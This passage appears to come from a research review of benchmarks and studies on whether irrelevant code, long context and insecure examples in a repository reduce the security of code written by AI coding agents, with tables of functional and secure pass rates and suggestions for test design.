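The last row looks odd because of memorisation. These vulnerabilities and their fixes are public, and models have seen many of them in training. Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* excludes 63 solutions in which the model recalled the original fix. The exclusions also lower the functional pass rate, so the jump in the secure share to 57% may have little to do with better security judgement. In *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*, Compagna (2026) reports that excluding recalled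 solutions lowers Claude Opus 5's secure pass rate from 46.4% to 32.4%.

Recall can also distort an erosion test. If distracting text makes a model less likely to reproduce a fix from memory, the secure pass rate will fall even though the model handles unfamiliar code as well as before. Recall can also make code less secure. Wu and colleagues found Fable 5 reproducing original code with its vulnerability intact. A tester should therefore check for recall at every load level. Shen and colleagues took the simple precaution of renaming a local variable in each task, after which they no longer saw models repeat the original code word for word.

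Compagna's leaderboard scores also leave out tasks whose security tests demand details nobody would be likely to guess. Haynes (2026) counts 67 secure solutions among Fable 5.1's 156 working ones in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*. With a score of 37.4%, that implies 179 of the 200 tasks were scored. One task more or less changes the score by about half a percentage point, which probably explains why Compagna (2026) gives Fable 5.1 36.9% in a later post on GPT-6 Astra.

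### Industry test series

Veracode, which sells code-scanning tools, has published a series of results since July 2025. It gives models ordinary programming requests in four languages, with no security instruction, and checks their code for four kinds of flaw. *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%* (Constantin, 2026) reported an average pass rate of 56% in July 2026, after Veracode had tracked more than 100 models over a year. In the October edition, which covered 18 models, the average rose to 62%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%.

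Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, broke the gain down by type of flaw. Scores for weak cryptography and SQL injection (smuggling database commands into input) stayed roughly flat, at 87% and 84%. The score for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs in another user's browser, rose only from 15% to 18%, so most of the improvement came from log injection, the forging of log entries. Vonk could not find the number of tasks per language or flaw in Veracode's announcements, so it is hard to know how much a few points mean.

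Veracode's pass rate measures flaws and not whether the program works, so it can't show whether security falls before correctness. Another industry-funded study reports both. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes tests that Ilya Kabanov ran on four models in July 2026, with funding from the security company Checkmarx. Across 200 tasks from two established benchmarks, the models wrote working code 83% to 95% of the time, and code that both worked and avoided the flaw each task targeted 24% to 36% of the time. An earlier generation of models wrote working code only 44% to 61% of the time.

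### Which benchmark suits which question

None of the six benchmarks varies the amount of context, so a tester has to add that variation or use CASE-Bench for irrelevant code and MT-Sec for requests spread over several turns.

BaxBench is probably the best starting point for testing the effect of distracting text. The agent begins with an empty folder, so the tester controls nearly everything in the context. About 60% of attempts in the October runs were secure at baseline, which leaves room to measure a decline. DualGauge offers the same control and lets a tester run identical specifications in three languages, but under 15% of its tasks end in secure code, so a decline would be harder to detect.

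Testing how an insecure exemplar or a missing safeguard affects an agent requires a real project in which to plant or remove code. SusVibes and LSCBench both supply real projects. Because agents solve few of these benchmarks' tasks securely, the tester first has to use repeated clean runs to find the tasks that the agent being tested usually solves securely. That set of tasks won't carry over to other agents. Fable 5 solved 113 of LSCBench's 450 tasks securely, but only 19 were solved securely by all six models that Wu and colleagues tested.

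Under added load, security may fall before correctness partly because agents can run functional tests and fix what fails, which protects correctness but leaves security exposed. LSCBench hides both its functional and security tests, while in SusVibes an agent may have functional tests to run. On one SusVibes task, Compagna describes Fable 5.1 writing a section, running 34 functional tests, fixing what failed and repeating. If this explanation is right, added load should widen the gap between correctness and security more where the agent can run such tests. Hiding and revealing the tests within one benchmark would be a better check than comparing SusVibes with LSCBench, since the two differ in much else.

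SecRepoBench is attractive for a first experiment on memory errors because it has a high baseline and many small tasks. SecureVibeBench is suited to testing whether agents repeat the mistakes that people made in the same situation. Its static scan for new flaws can also help detect mistakes that load leads an agent to make but that the original developer did not. Chen and colleagues label programs flagged by the scan "suspicious" instead of vulnerable because the scanner raises false alarms.

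Cost also limits the choice of benchmark. Fable 5.1's run through the 200 SusVibes tasks cost $672. At that rate, three runs at each of four load levels would cost about $8,000. Haynes notes that most of the cost comes from agents re-reading their own context, so loaded runs will cost more. Fable 5.2 was 72% cheaper, so the same experiment would cost about $2,300, excluding the extra cost of load.

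### Coverage of input validation, secure defaults and least privilege

Several benchmarks cover input validation well. LSCBench has 40 vulnerabilities that involve injection, 24 that involve paths or uploaded files, and 16 labeled as input validation or resource limits. Across its six models, the secure pass rate was about 24% for the first two groups and 15% for the third. DualGauge covers 90 CWE categories, many of which involve untrusted input. In SecRepoBench and SecureVibeBench, validation mostly means checking lengths and bounds before accessing memory.

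Those two benchmarks provide little evidence about the other requirements. Their exploit test is an input that crashes a vulnerable program, so it would miss a program that lets every visitor read every file without crashing.

Failures of secure defaults also appear in the other benchmarks, often under another name. One SusVibes task comes from Home Assistant, software for controlling household devices. Its original code served the error log from a static address without a login check, just as the upload endpoint served its pictures. The weakness is labelled CWE-200 (information exposure). Fable 5.1 read the code that serves static files, noticed that it bypassed authentication, and wrote a protected page instead. No other agent on the leaderboard had solved that task securely.

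One LSCBench task required a service to parse uploaded files in YAML, a text format for settings. The library's default parser is insecure because it creates whatever Java object the file names. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol chose the library's safe parser. Three other models chose the default, so an uploaded file could make the server create files of the attacker's choosing. Counting by label would also miss this case, because it is labeled CWE-502 (deserialization of untrusted data).

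For least privilege, the benchmarks mainly test whether one user can reach another user's data. LSCBench has 17 vulnerabilities of this general kind, where authorization is missing or incorrect, or the user can change an identifier. It also has a few cases where the program itself has more access than it needs. In one, a server for AI models accepts an address from the user and fetches whatever is there, including files on its own disk. The real fix confines the server to the models folder, but the code from all six tested models let it read any file.

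Coverage of over-broad permissions looks thin. The CWE has entries for them, such as CWE-250 (execution with unnecessary privileges) and CWE-276 (incorrect default permissions), but neither is among LSCBench's 24 weakness types, and none of the 24 is specific to insecure defaults. Testing by attacking through the website may be part of the reason. If the upload endpoint saves files that every account on the server can read, such an attack still fails, because the permission matters only after an attacker has got in some other way.

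A tester who cares about such permissions can inspect the result directly. For the upload endpoint, two lines after a successful upload are enough:

```python
mode = saved_file.stat().st_mode
assert mode & 0o077 == 0    # no access for other accounts
```

For a database, the test could log in with the application's credentials and try to delete a table that the application never needs to delete. Like the Django test, these checks might fail a sound design, such as one that deliberately shares files with a group of accounts. The tester should first decide which permissions the task needs.

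### Why a gap at baseline does not show erosion

Wu and colleagues measured the rates of 91% working and 25% secure without adding a distraction, so these rates don't prove that agents drop security while they concentrate on function.

In an invented example, distracting context lowers the share of one agent's code that works from 90% to 72%, and the share that both works and is secure from 25% to 20%. The gap between the two shares is wide throughout, but 28% of the working code is secure in both conditions, so there is no erosion. A second agent's code still works 90% of the time, but the share that both works and is secure falls from 80% to 60%. This agent starts with a narrow gap and looks far safer, yet the secure share of its working code has fallen from 89% to 67%.

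Some of the gap between working and secure code on these benchmarks may already come from distracting context, since a SusVibes project averages 236,000 lines and an agent reads many files before it writes anything. However, the gap also appears on tasks with no project to read. In the October run of BaxBench, a single call to a model produced 26 working programs, nine of which were not secure. On DualGauge, the strongest model passed the functional tests on nearly 39% of Python tasks, but passed both the functional and security tests on fewer than 15%.

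Task selection also guarantees some gap, because SusVibes and LSCBench select code that human developers got wrong, and LSCBench favours the harder cases. Their scores therefore overstate how often an agent's everyday code is vulnerable. Some models also seem to have learned the vulnerable version. In the failures that Wu and colleagues audited, GPT-5.6-Sol often rebuilt the original code from memory, including the flaw.

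Individual runs suggest that the choice between secure and insecure code often comes early. On the YAML task, Kimi-K3 read the specification and eleven other files, then wrote the class with the unsafe parser at step 5 of 27. It spent much of the remaining session on 33 checks of its own, none of which tried a hostile file. This extra work did not remove the vulnerability, and across LSCBench, secure solutions generally took about as many steps as vulnerable ones. These results are more consistent with the agent never considering the safeguard than with it losing track of it.

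LSCBench's three task sizes come closer to a test, because the same 150 vulnerabilities appear at each size. The secure shares below follow from the pass rates that Wu and colleagues report for the smallest and largest tasks:

| Model | Functional, function → source tree | Secure, function → source tree | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 93.3% → 88.7% | 22.0% → 26.7% | 24% → 30% |
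| GPT-5.6-Sol | 94.0% → 84.7% | 20.0% → 30.7% | 21% → 36% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 96.7% → 80.7% | 22.7% → 21.3% | 23% → 26% |
| GLM-5.3 | 94.7% → 78.0% | 24.7% → 22.0% | 26% → 28% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0% → 61.3% | 22.7% → 16.0% | 27% → 26% |
| Kimi-K3 | 96.7% → 85.3% | 18.0% → 19.3% | 19% → 23% |

The secure pass rate falls for three of the six models, although Wu and colleagues write that it is flat or rising for every model. Even so, correctness falls more than security in this table, the opposite of what one would expect from the hypothesis. Some of the rise could come from comparing different sets of working programs. On the 52 vulnerabilities where every model wrote working code at all three sizes, the secure share rises for four models and falls for GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

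However, a larger task differs from a fuller context because it also removes more of the original code. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a small gap follows the surrounding structure and repeats the original mistake, while one that designs a whole module chooses its own checks. The benefit of choosing its own checks could hide any harm from the extra length.

A comparison in SecRepoBench suggests the opposite but is just as hard to interpret. GPT-5 on its own wrote working code for 54.1% of tasks and secure working code for 39.3%. With OpenHands, which let it explore the repository, those rates rose to 79.6% and 51.3%, but the share of working code that was secure fell from 73% to 64%. The agent had more in its context, which could explain the drop. But it also solved many tasks that the model alone could not, and those may be harder to solve securely.

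## Testing the effect of irrelevant code and long context

Yu and colleagues ran the most direct test of the hypothesis so far. They kept the task, the prompt and the exploit fixed and changed only the other code the model saw. Irrelevant code had almost no effect on security, but one insecure example had a clear effect, as did moving a safeguard to the middle of a long context. These results may not carry over to agents, because each model answered a single prompt and could not search the project or run tests.

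### How CASE-Bench controls the context

The experiments use CASE-Bench, a set of 145 tasks based on 144 publicly recorded vulnerabilities in 51 open-source projects. One task comes from libjpeg-turbo, an image library. Its GIF reader accepted images with a width of zero, which led to a division by zero. In simplified form, the reader lacked the last two lines of this code:

```c
width  = read_number(file);
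height = read_number(file);
if (width == 0 || height == 0)
    reject("image has no pixels");
```

Other image readers in the same project already had a check like this.

To make a task, a security expert took the version of the project just before the fix and deleted the code that the fix would change. This masked region has a median length of ten lines, and the longest is 1,207. The model receives a written requirement, the file with a placeholder for the masked region, and a block of code from elsewhere in the project, and it writes only the missing code. None of the requirements mention an attack or a defence. For example, the requirement for the GIF reader is to parse the image dimensions, with no mention that they may be zero.

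Each program then gets one of the four outcomes described earlier. Both correct-but-exploitable and secure programs count towards the functional pass rate. In 51 tasks the original fix also changed other files, and those files stay vulnerable during the test. To check that such tasks are still solvable, a reviewer who had not seen the fix wrote a secure version of each masked region. In 143 of the 145 tasks, that version passed the functional tests and resisted the exploit.

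In the GIF task, a small piece of context made GPT-5.4's code secure. With four different contexts that lacked a zero check, the model's code passed the functional tests but failed the exploit test in every run. A fifth context happened to include the zero check from the Targa image reader. The model copied the check, and its code was secure in every run.

Two experts labelled the safeguards and insecure exemplars in each project. In 74 tasks the project contained an insecure exemplar, usually similar code with the same flaw, still unfixed. The experts also recorded where a model could learn the security rule. The rule follows from the requirement and the open file in only 38 tasks, from code elsewhere in the project in 99, and from neither in the remaining eight.

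In most tasks, the open file alone therefore doesn't give a model the rule, so adding irrelevant code to it can't show whether such code affects whether the model follows the rule. For this reason, the main edits start from what Yu and colleagues call the reference context, which contains the labelled safeguards and the path that untrusted input takes through the program. It averages 2,700 tokens. Each edit changes one element of this context, for instance by appending irrelevant code, inserting an exemplar or moving a safeguard. All the exemplars come from the projects themselves.

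### Results for irrelevant code, exemplars and position

| Change to the context | Outcome measured | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Append 2,000 to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code | Correct but exploitable | At most +0.9 |
| Insert one insecure exemplar | Correct but exploitable | +6.3 |
| Insert irrelevant code of the same length in the same place | Correct but exploitable | +0.6 |
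| Put the safeguard in the middle of 4,000 tokens | Secure | −0.6 |
| Put the safeguard in the middle of 64,000 tokens | Secure | −5.9 |
| Add up to 128,000 tokens of the project to an empty context block | Functional | +4.0 |
| Same | Secure | −0.5 |

Appending 32,000 tokens made the average reference context about 13 times as long, yet at most nine more programs in a thousand became correct but exploitable. Another condition, tested on all six models, added about 3,900 tokens of irrelevant security-themed code from a different project to the open file. The functional pass rate changed little, from 56.9% to 56.2%, as did the secure pass rate, from 12.6% to 12.9%.

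The exemplar led to far more exploitable programs than irrelevant code of the same length, even though the correct safeguard was still in the context. Three models each attempted all 74 tasks three times, giving 666 programs per condition. The exemplar added about 42 exploitable programs, compared with about four for the irrelevant code. In a second starting context, which a coding agent had selected for its usefulness to the task, an exemplar raised the rate of exploitable programs by 4.8 percentage points.

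The position result is the study's best evidence that a long context can harm security. The safeguard's position hardly mattered at 4,000 tokens, but at 64,000 tokens, putting it in the middle lowered the rate of secure programs by 5.9 percentage points. That is roughly a quarter of the secure programs if the starting rate was near 24.8%, the six models' average with the reference context. Appending irrelevant code probably did less harm because it left the safeguard close to one end.

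Coding agents may often be in the worse position. For example, an agent working on the upload endpoint might read the project's filename helper early, then open several other files and run the tests before writing the endpoint. The helper would then be deep inside the context. But unlike the models in this experiment, the agent can open the file again.

### Why more project code can hurt when irrelevant code does not

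Real tools add code because it seems relevant. One retrieval method in the study picks code that resembles the code around the masked region. The secure pass rate was 13.5% with no retrieved code. It rose to 16.6% with 8,000 tokens of retrieved code, then fell to 14.6% with 32,000, although the extra code included more of the functions that the original fix used. Two other retrieval methods peaked at 4,000 tokens.

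The share of contexts with at least one insecure example also rose with length, from 41% at 8,000 tokens to 90% at 32,000. A search for similar code easily finds an unfixed copy of the same flaw, because the copy does nearly the same job. A central permission check looks different from the code that should call it, so the search is less likely to find it.

A rough calculation suggests that exemplars could explain much of the 2.0-point decline in the secure pass rate. The 41% and 90% are probably shares of the 74 tasks whose project has an exemplar, because 90% of all 145 tasks would be more than 74. If so, the longer contexts included an exemplar in about 36 more tasks, a quarter of the benchmark. If an exemplar raises the rate of exploitable code in those tasks by 4.8 to 6.3 points, the average over all tasks rises by 1.2 to 1.6 points. However, a study of this size can't reliably distinguish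 a 2-point change from chance, and the longer contexts may also have placed some safeguards in the middle, where they were easier to miss.

The 128,000-token condition fills the context with the project's own files, starting with those in the same folder as the file the model has to complete. At first, the result looks more like a loss of security, because the secure share of working code fell from 22.1% to 19.9% while the functional pass rate rose.

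But most of that fall could happen without any program losing a safeguard. The added code helped the models complete tasks they had previously failed. If all these newly working programs were exploitable, the secure share would drop to 20.7% even if every secure program stayed secure. That accounts for about two thirds of the decline. The rest comes from the half-point fall in the secure pass rate, which is well within chance variation.

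### How much the flat result rules out

The 0.9-point limit applies only to the rate of correct-but-exploitable code, which can stay flat while security gets worse. With the reference context, 62.3% of programs worked and 24.8% were secure, leaving 37.5% correct but exploitable. If irrelevant code had stopped five secure programs from working in every hundred attempts and changed nothing else, the correct-but-exploitable rate would still be 37.5%, but the secure share of working code would have fallen from 40% to 35%.

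In that example, the functional pass rate also falls by five points. But if it stays constant, as the hypothesis predicts at moderate loads, any drop in the number of secure programs must be matched by an equal rise in the number of correct but exploitable ones. The measure therefore does detect the pattern that matters most here, a decline in security without a decline in working code.

Low statistical power is a bigger problem. The 5.6-point detection threshold for the main comparisons implies a standard error of about 1.5 to 2 points. With the same precision, a 95% interval around a 0.9-point rise would extend to 4 or 5 points. The edits used three models instead of six, which probably widens the interval further. A true rise of 4 points would mean that irrelevant code had made about one in six secure programs exploitable, which many developers would want to know. The similar results for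 2,000, 8,000 and 32,000 tokens are somewhat reassuring, since a strong dilution effect should grow with length.

The low baseline also limits what the experiment can show about particular requirements. Even with the reference context, only 17.6% of programs for the 25 access-control tasks were secure. With three models and three attempts each, that would be about 40 secure programs, too few to reveal a modest decline. The results therefore support a weaker conclusion for least privilege than for input validation. CASE-Bench also excludes vulnerabilities whose fix changed more than ten files, so it provides little evidence about rules that developers have to apply throughout a project.

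Testing single prompts also removes the feedback from functional tests, which may be the main reason to expect security to decline before functionality. The model completes a small gap in a finished file, whereas an agent may have to design a whole endpoint. If adding irrelevant code doesn't change the results, that is good evidence that it doesn't directly make these models omit safeguards, but much weaker evidence about agents that work and test for an hour.

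### How irrelevant text affects working code

Irrelevant text can clearly damage functional performance, at least in small models. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, used HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. They put the function's description at the start of the prompt and the instruction to complete it at the end, then filled the space between with essays or blank space. The table shows the percentage of problems solved at each length of filler:

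| Model and filler | No filler | 7,500 tokens | 15,000 tokens | 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, essays | 57.3% | 37.2% | 16.4% | 9.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, blank space | 57.3% | 45.1% | 44.5% | 25.6% |
| Mistral-7B, essays | 34.8% | 17.1% | 11.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o, blank space | 68.3% | 68.3% | 68.3% | 65.2% |
| Gemini 2.0, blank space | 86.0% | 75.0% | 83.5% | 84.2% |

With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama could still recite the description and instruction word for word in about 89% of cases, so it did not fail because it couldn't find the problem. Its score still fell to 7.3% when Du and colleagues blocked its attention to the filler, which left only the added distance between description and instruction. The two larger models held up much better, but they had only blank space as filler in this test.

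One remedy was to have the model recite the relevant text and then solve the problem from the recitation alone. On maths problems with 26,250 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral's score from 35.5% to 66.7%. It would be less useful for an implicit security requirement, because the model has nothing to recite unless the context contains a safeguard.

Irrelevant code has a similar effect on small models. In *Trace Gadgets*, Mächtle, Loose and colleagues (2025) asked each model to predict what 100 short functions would return, surrounding each function with more and more unrelated ones. Phi-4, a small open model, fell from over 70% correct to about 10%, while the scores of Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o dropped only slightly. Predicting an output is easier to grade than writing a program, but both require the ability to follow code.

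The kind of filler matters as well as its length. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, placed school maths problems at the end or in the middle of three kinds of text. With 64,000 tokens of encyclopedia and news articles, moving the problem from the end to the middle changed the scores of three of the five models by no more than 4 points. With solved maths problems as filler, one of those three, MiMo-v2-Flash, fell from 96% to 8%.

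The apparent reason is that the models answered a neighbouring problem instead. Across the five models, 76% of the errors in the middle position matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% at the end. This resembles the CASE-Bench result, where code for a similar job did a lot of harm but unrelated code did little.

Newer models are less affected by some kinds of filler. Three of four later releases stayed within 6 points at 64,000 tokens of solved problems, but all four lost 16 to 56 points when the filler was unanswered problems. At 8,000 tokens, adding a second copy of the target problem at the end brought all nine models back to within 4 points of their end-position score. A tester could similarly try repeating a buried safeguard just before the model writes the code.

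*Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models with relevant information at the start, middle or end of long Java and COBOL contexts. Most of the models did best when it was near the end, particularly in COBOL, and some did worst when it was at the start, so the middle is not always the worst position. A test of one agent should therefore place the safeguard at several depths.

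### Long context in agent runs

Models also do worse when a realistic coding task puts a lot of code into one prompt. *LongCodeBench* (Rando, Kyuragi et al., 2025) tested question answering and bug fixing with contexts of up to a million tokens. It reported scores dropping from 29% to 3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 70.2% to 40% for Qwen2.5. These models are old, and their scores probably understate what current models can do.

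Agents can avoid much of this difficulty by working in small steps. *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* (2026) concludes that SWE-bench, a popular set of bug-fixing tasks, is unsuitable for testing long context when agents make repeated calls. Models failed when they had to solve long tasks in one attempt without search. An agent's good functional score therefore doesn't show that it handles a full context well, because it may have kept the relevant code close to where it needed it.

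*Context Has a Price* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a test of irrelevant code in agents. The experiment added up to about 14,000 tokens of code to the prompts of agents that fix bugs in Python projects. Relevant code reduced the number of read and search commands by 32% on one set of 80 tasks. Random code of the same length left the number practically unchanged, at 0.68 more commands per run, so it did not cause useless searches. The experiment provides less evidence about how agents write code with irrelevant code in their context, because it removed the added code at the agent's first edit, or at the eighth turn if that came sooner.

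They also tested the reverse, deleting old command output as the agent worked. If accumulated output seriously impaired the agent, deleting it should have produced more correct fixes. On 201 tasks, keeping only the ten latest outputs changed the share of bugs fixed by −0.5 points for one model and +2.0 for another, too little to distinguish from no effect. The comparison is imperfect because deletion also removes useful information, which the agents sometimes had to fetch again. For GLM-4.7-Flash, whose runs were much longer, one deletion method raised the share by 7.8 points because fewer runs hit the context limit.

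Material from other tasks may be more harmful than random code. *SWE Context Bench* (2026) gave five coding agents reusable context from related tasks. This context helped when it was short and well chosen, but when the agents retrieved it freely, performance often improved little and sometimes fell, especially if the retrieved context was irrelevant.

Re-reading added text can make runs more expensive. In the experiments by Yang, Dong and colleagues, the relevant code raised the cost of runs by 33% to 42%, even when repeated text cost a tenth of the normal price. Running both conditions side by side on one server can hide this increase, because one run may reuse text the server has already processed for the other. In one comparison, this made a 36% increase look like 8%.

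### Whether security or correctness falls first

None of these experiments measures an agent's functional and secure pass rates at several levels of irrelevant text, so which of the two falls first has to be inferred from separate studies. Correctness clearly falls for small models. Llama-3.1-8B lost more than four fifths of its working programs when 30,000 tokens of essays were added to its context. Security may fall even faster, but so few programs work with that much irrelevant text that the difference matters little in practice.

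Stronger models seem to maintain both functionality and security when given irrelevant context. GPT-4o wrote nearly as many working programs with blank filler as without it, and the three models in the CASE-Bench edits produced almost no additional exploitable code when 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code were added. These results come from different models and tasks, and a small decline in security could have gone undetected, but they don't support the idea that irrelevant text reduces security before functionality.

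The order may be reversed when the added text resembles the task. If a model copies the answer to a neighbouring maths problem, it gets its own problem wrong and its functional score drops. But if it copies a GIF reader without the zero check, the code still opens ordinary images and passes the functional tests, so only an exploit test reveals the mistake.

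## Testing the effect of insecure code in the repository

Yu and colleagues found that putting an insecure example in a model's prompt raised the rate of exploitable code by 6.3 percentage points. A coding agent finds its own examples, so it might skip an insecure one or look for a better one. Sun and colleagues let agents explore the project freely, and every agent still wrote less secure code when the existing code was insecure. The effect was a few percentage points when agents could ignore the existing code, and far larger when they had to fill a gap in a project that contained very similar code.

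### Two experiments that change only the surrounding code

The first experiment has 96 tasks, adapted from a benchmark similar to BaxBench. In each task, the agent writes one of 24 small web applications in one of four frameworks. Up to five finished applications sit in neighbouring folders, but the new application doesn't depend on them and the agent doesn't need to open them. Sun and colleagues ran each task with secure neighbours, with insecure neighbours and with none. If the task were the upload endpoint, an insecure neighbour might be an invoice service that saves files under whatever name the client sends.

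The secure and insecure neighbours differ only by small patches, each fixing one type of weakness, such as path traversal or SQL injection. Both versions pass their functional tests. The agent's own program has to pass functional tests and withstand a set of exploits. With three runs per task, each agent made 288 attempts in each condition.

The second experiment uses 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects, including the video library FFmpeg. Sun and colleagues started from known memory errors, removed the code around each one, and wrote a description of the missing function that does not mention the weakness. The two tasks in a pair differ only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project has the safeguard. In both versions, the exploit crashed the original vulnerable code and failed against the official fix, so the edits to the surrounding code had not themselves created or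 removed the vulnerability. Each agent made five attempts per task, or 100 in each condition.

The C/C++ experiment tests functionality only by checking that the project builds. A function that returned an error for every input could pass this check and also resist the exploit. The experiment can therefore show that insecure code in the repository leads agents to write more exploitable code, but not whether the code they write still works correctly.

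### A small effect from neighbours and a large one from similar code

This table shows how many percentage points the secure pass rate on the web tasks changed compared with having no neighbours. The decline for GPT-5.6 Sol and the gain for Claude Opus 5 are derived from the other published figures.

| Model | Insecure neighbours | Secure neighbours | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | −4.5 | +1.4 | 5.9 |
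| Claude Opus 5 | −2.1 | +2.8 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −3.5 | +9.0 | 12.5 |
| Average | −3.4 | +4.4 | 7.8 |

The 3.4-point average decline is weak evidence by itself. If all 288 attempts were independent, the standard error of one agent's change would be about 4 points, although running the same tasks in every condition should reduce it. The 7.8-point gap between secure and insecure neighbours is harder to attribute to chance.

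In the C/C++ experiment, the five models' secure pass rates were on average 35.4 points lower in insecure surroundings than in secure ones, with gaps ranging from 25 to 49 points. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest gap, falling from 91% to 42%. The two newest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, were affected too. GPT-5.6 Sol lost 49 successful attempts, and each task was attempted five times, so the loss must involve at least ten of the 20 tasks and can't be explained by a few unusual ones.

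The agent's memory of these public projects can't easily explain the gap either, because it would be the same in both versions. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to retrieve the original source code in half of its attempts but had no network access.

However, we shouldn't expect a gap of 35.4 points in an average repository, because Sun and colleagues chose tasks with a close match elsewhere in the project. An automated search found a sufficiently similar piece of code for only 253 of 804 candidates. The gap also combines the harm from insecure code with the help from secure code. The C/C++ experiment can't separate the two because it has no version without similar code. On the web tasks, more than half of the gap came from the help from secure code.

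To measure the harm alone, a tester could add the control that Yu and colleagues used, unrelated code of the same length.

### A length check that the agent copied or left out

One pair of tasks comes from OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards. The agent must complete a function that chooses a location for a new file on the card. The function copies the path of the parent folder, appends a two-byte file number, and increases the number until it finds a free location. OpenSC stores the path in a fixed-size array. If the parent path already fills the array, the two extra bytes overwrite the memory after it.

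The project has a similar function for another brand of card, MyEID. In simplified form, its secure version looks like this:

```c
path = parent_path;
if (path.len >= MAX_PATH - 2)      /* missing in the insecure version */
    return ERROR;
path.value[path.len++] = id / 256;
path.value[path.len++] = id % 256;
```

Sun and colleagues published one attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol in each version of the project. In the insecure version, the agent searched for related functions and opened the one for MyEID. It also checked the project's history for an earlier copy of the missing function, but found only the placeholder. It then wrote that the MyEID code had the same pattern and pasted that code in without a length check. The project built, and the exploit crashed the program.

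In the secure version, the agent found the same MyEID function, this time with the check. It said it was "applying that block verbatim", and the exploit failed. None of its visible messages in this attempt mention path lengths or security. The agent did much the same thing both times, and whether its code was secure depended on whether the code it copied was secure.

### Evidence that agents imitate code that fits the task

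Secure neighbours raised the secure pass rate even though they take up about as much of the context as insecure ones, so the amount of added code can't explain the harm from insecure ones. When the prompt asked for code in the existing style, going from one neighbour to five increased both the harm from insecure neighbours and the benefit from secure ones.

Sun and colleagues also tried neighbouring code whose weaknesses did not apply to the new application. For example, a mail-merge preview tool tested only for cross-site scripting could sit beside code vulnerable only to command injection (running an attacker's commands on the server). Such code had small, inconsistent effects, even when agents were instructed to follow the existing style. So insecure code does not seem to make agents careless in general.

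In a narrower test, the neighbouring code had only one type of weakness. The new programs then had more of that weakness, while other weaknesses changed little. The increase was clearest for path traversal, cross-site scripting and poorly protected credentials. The secure pass rate is therefore unlikely to have fallen only because more programs stopped working.

Older models imitated insecure code even when it was commented out. In *Comment Traps*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) inserted commented-out defective code into 1,000 Python files and had GitHub Copilot and Cursor complete the files using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Compared with files without the comments, defects rose by 21% to 25% on average, and by up to 58% when the comments were in the worst position. Harmless commented-out code of the same length led to fewer defects than the defective code did.

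Defects also rose when the comment contained only the first half of the defective code, so the assistants must have been completing the pattern as well as copying it. Tagging the code as vulnerable made little difference, and telling the assistants not to refer to it reduced defects by at most 22%. But only 207 of the 1,000 original defects were security vulnerabilities, and the study used static analysis to identify defects.

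*SoK* (2025), a review of security problems in AI coding that includes new experiments, reached the opposite conclusion. It gave six models either the vulnerable or the patched version of 200 functions, then had them write similar code. Reproduction of vulnerabilities rose by only 1.0% to 5.5% with the vulnerable version, which was not statistically significant. But with 200 functions and a baseline near 45%, this comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 14 points, and would usually miss an effect of the size Yu and colleagues found. The result is evidence against a very large effect from one short example in those models, but provides little evidence about a moderate one.

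### What three instructions changed

Sun and colleagues repeated the experiments with a sentence or two added to the prompt. One instruction told agents to explore how the existing code was organised and follow its structure and style. Another told them to be careful with existing code and not bring in bugs from it. A third reminded them generally to follow security best practices and avoid common vulnerabilities.

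| Added instruction | Effect of insecure neighbours on web tasks | Gap in the C/C++ experiment |
|---|---|---|
| None | Secure pass rate falls by 2.1 to 4.5 points | 25 to 49 points |
| Follow the existing style | Larger falls for all three agents | 39 to 55 points |
| Be careful with existing code | No fall for Opus 5, a smaller one for GLM 5.3, no improvement for GPT-5.6 Sol | Between 11 and 32 points |
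| Follow security best practices | Smaller falls, tested together with the style instruction | Between 11 and 32 points |

The instruction to match the project's style doubled GLM 5.3's decline on the web tasks, from 4.5 to 9.0 points. It also increased the benefit of secure neighbouring code. The instruction is realistic, because developers often want new code to match the project, and its effect depends heavily on how secure the existing code is.

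The instruction to be careful narrowed the C/C++ gap for every agent. On the web tasks, it also reduced the benefit of secure neighbours. Sun and colleagues infer that the instruction makes agents rely less on all existing code, not just the insecure parts. The evidence for this is somewhat weak because they compare the careful instruction with the style instruction, which had increased the benefit of secure neighbours. Comparing it with no instruction would be a better test.

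The security reminder substantially raised the secure pass rate on web tasks without neighbours. With the reminder, secure neighbours raised the rate only a little further, while insecure ones still lowered it somewhat. In the C/C++ experiment, the reminder raised GPT-5.6 Sol's secure pass rate from 91% to 100% in secure surroundings and from 42% to 68% in insecure ones. It narrowed the gap between secure and insecure surroundings more than the careful instruction did for GLM 5.3 and both Claude models, but less for the two OpenAI models.

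### Forgetting, imitation, or a preference for consistency

Forgetting is a poor explanation for these results. The two versions of each C/C++ project contain almost the same amount of text, so the agent has about as much to keep track of in both. In the insecure version of OpenSC, the MyEID function also has no length check that the agent could have read and then forgotten.

Lack of knowledge doesn't explain them well either. The security reminder names no particular check, yet it helped GPT-5.6 Sol succeed in 26 more of its 100 attempts in insecure surroundings. Agents could also often find the problem afterwards. Sun and colleagues took vulnerable C/C++ programs written by three agents and asked each agent, "Does it contain any bugs?" The agents identified the specific vulnerability in 69.9% of reviews on average. GPT-6 Astra did so most often (75.8%) and Claude Opus 5.5 least often (64.2%).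 Generic warnings and unrelated bugs did not count.

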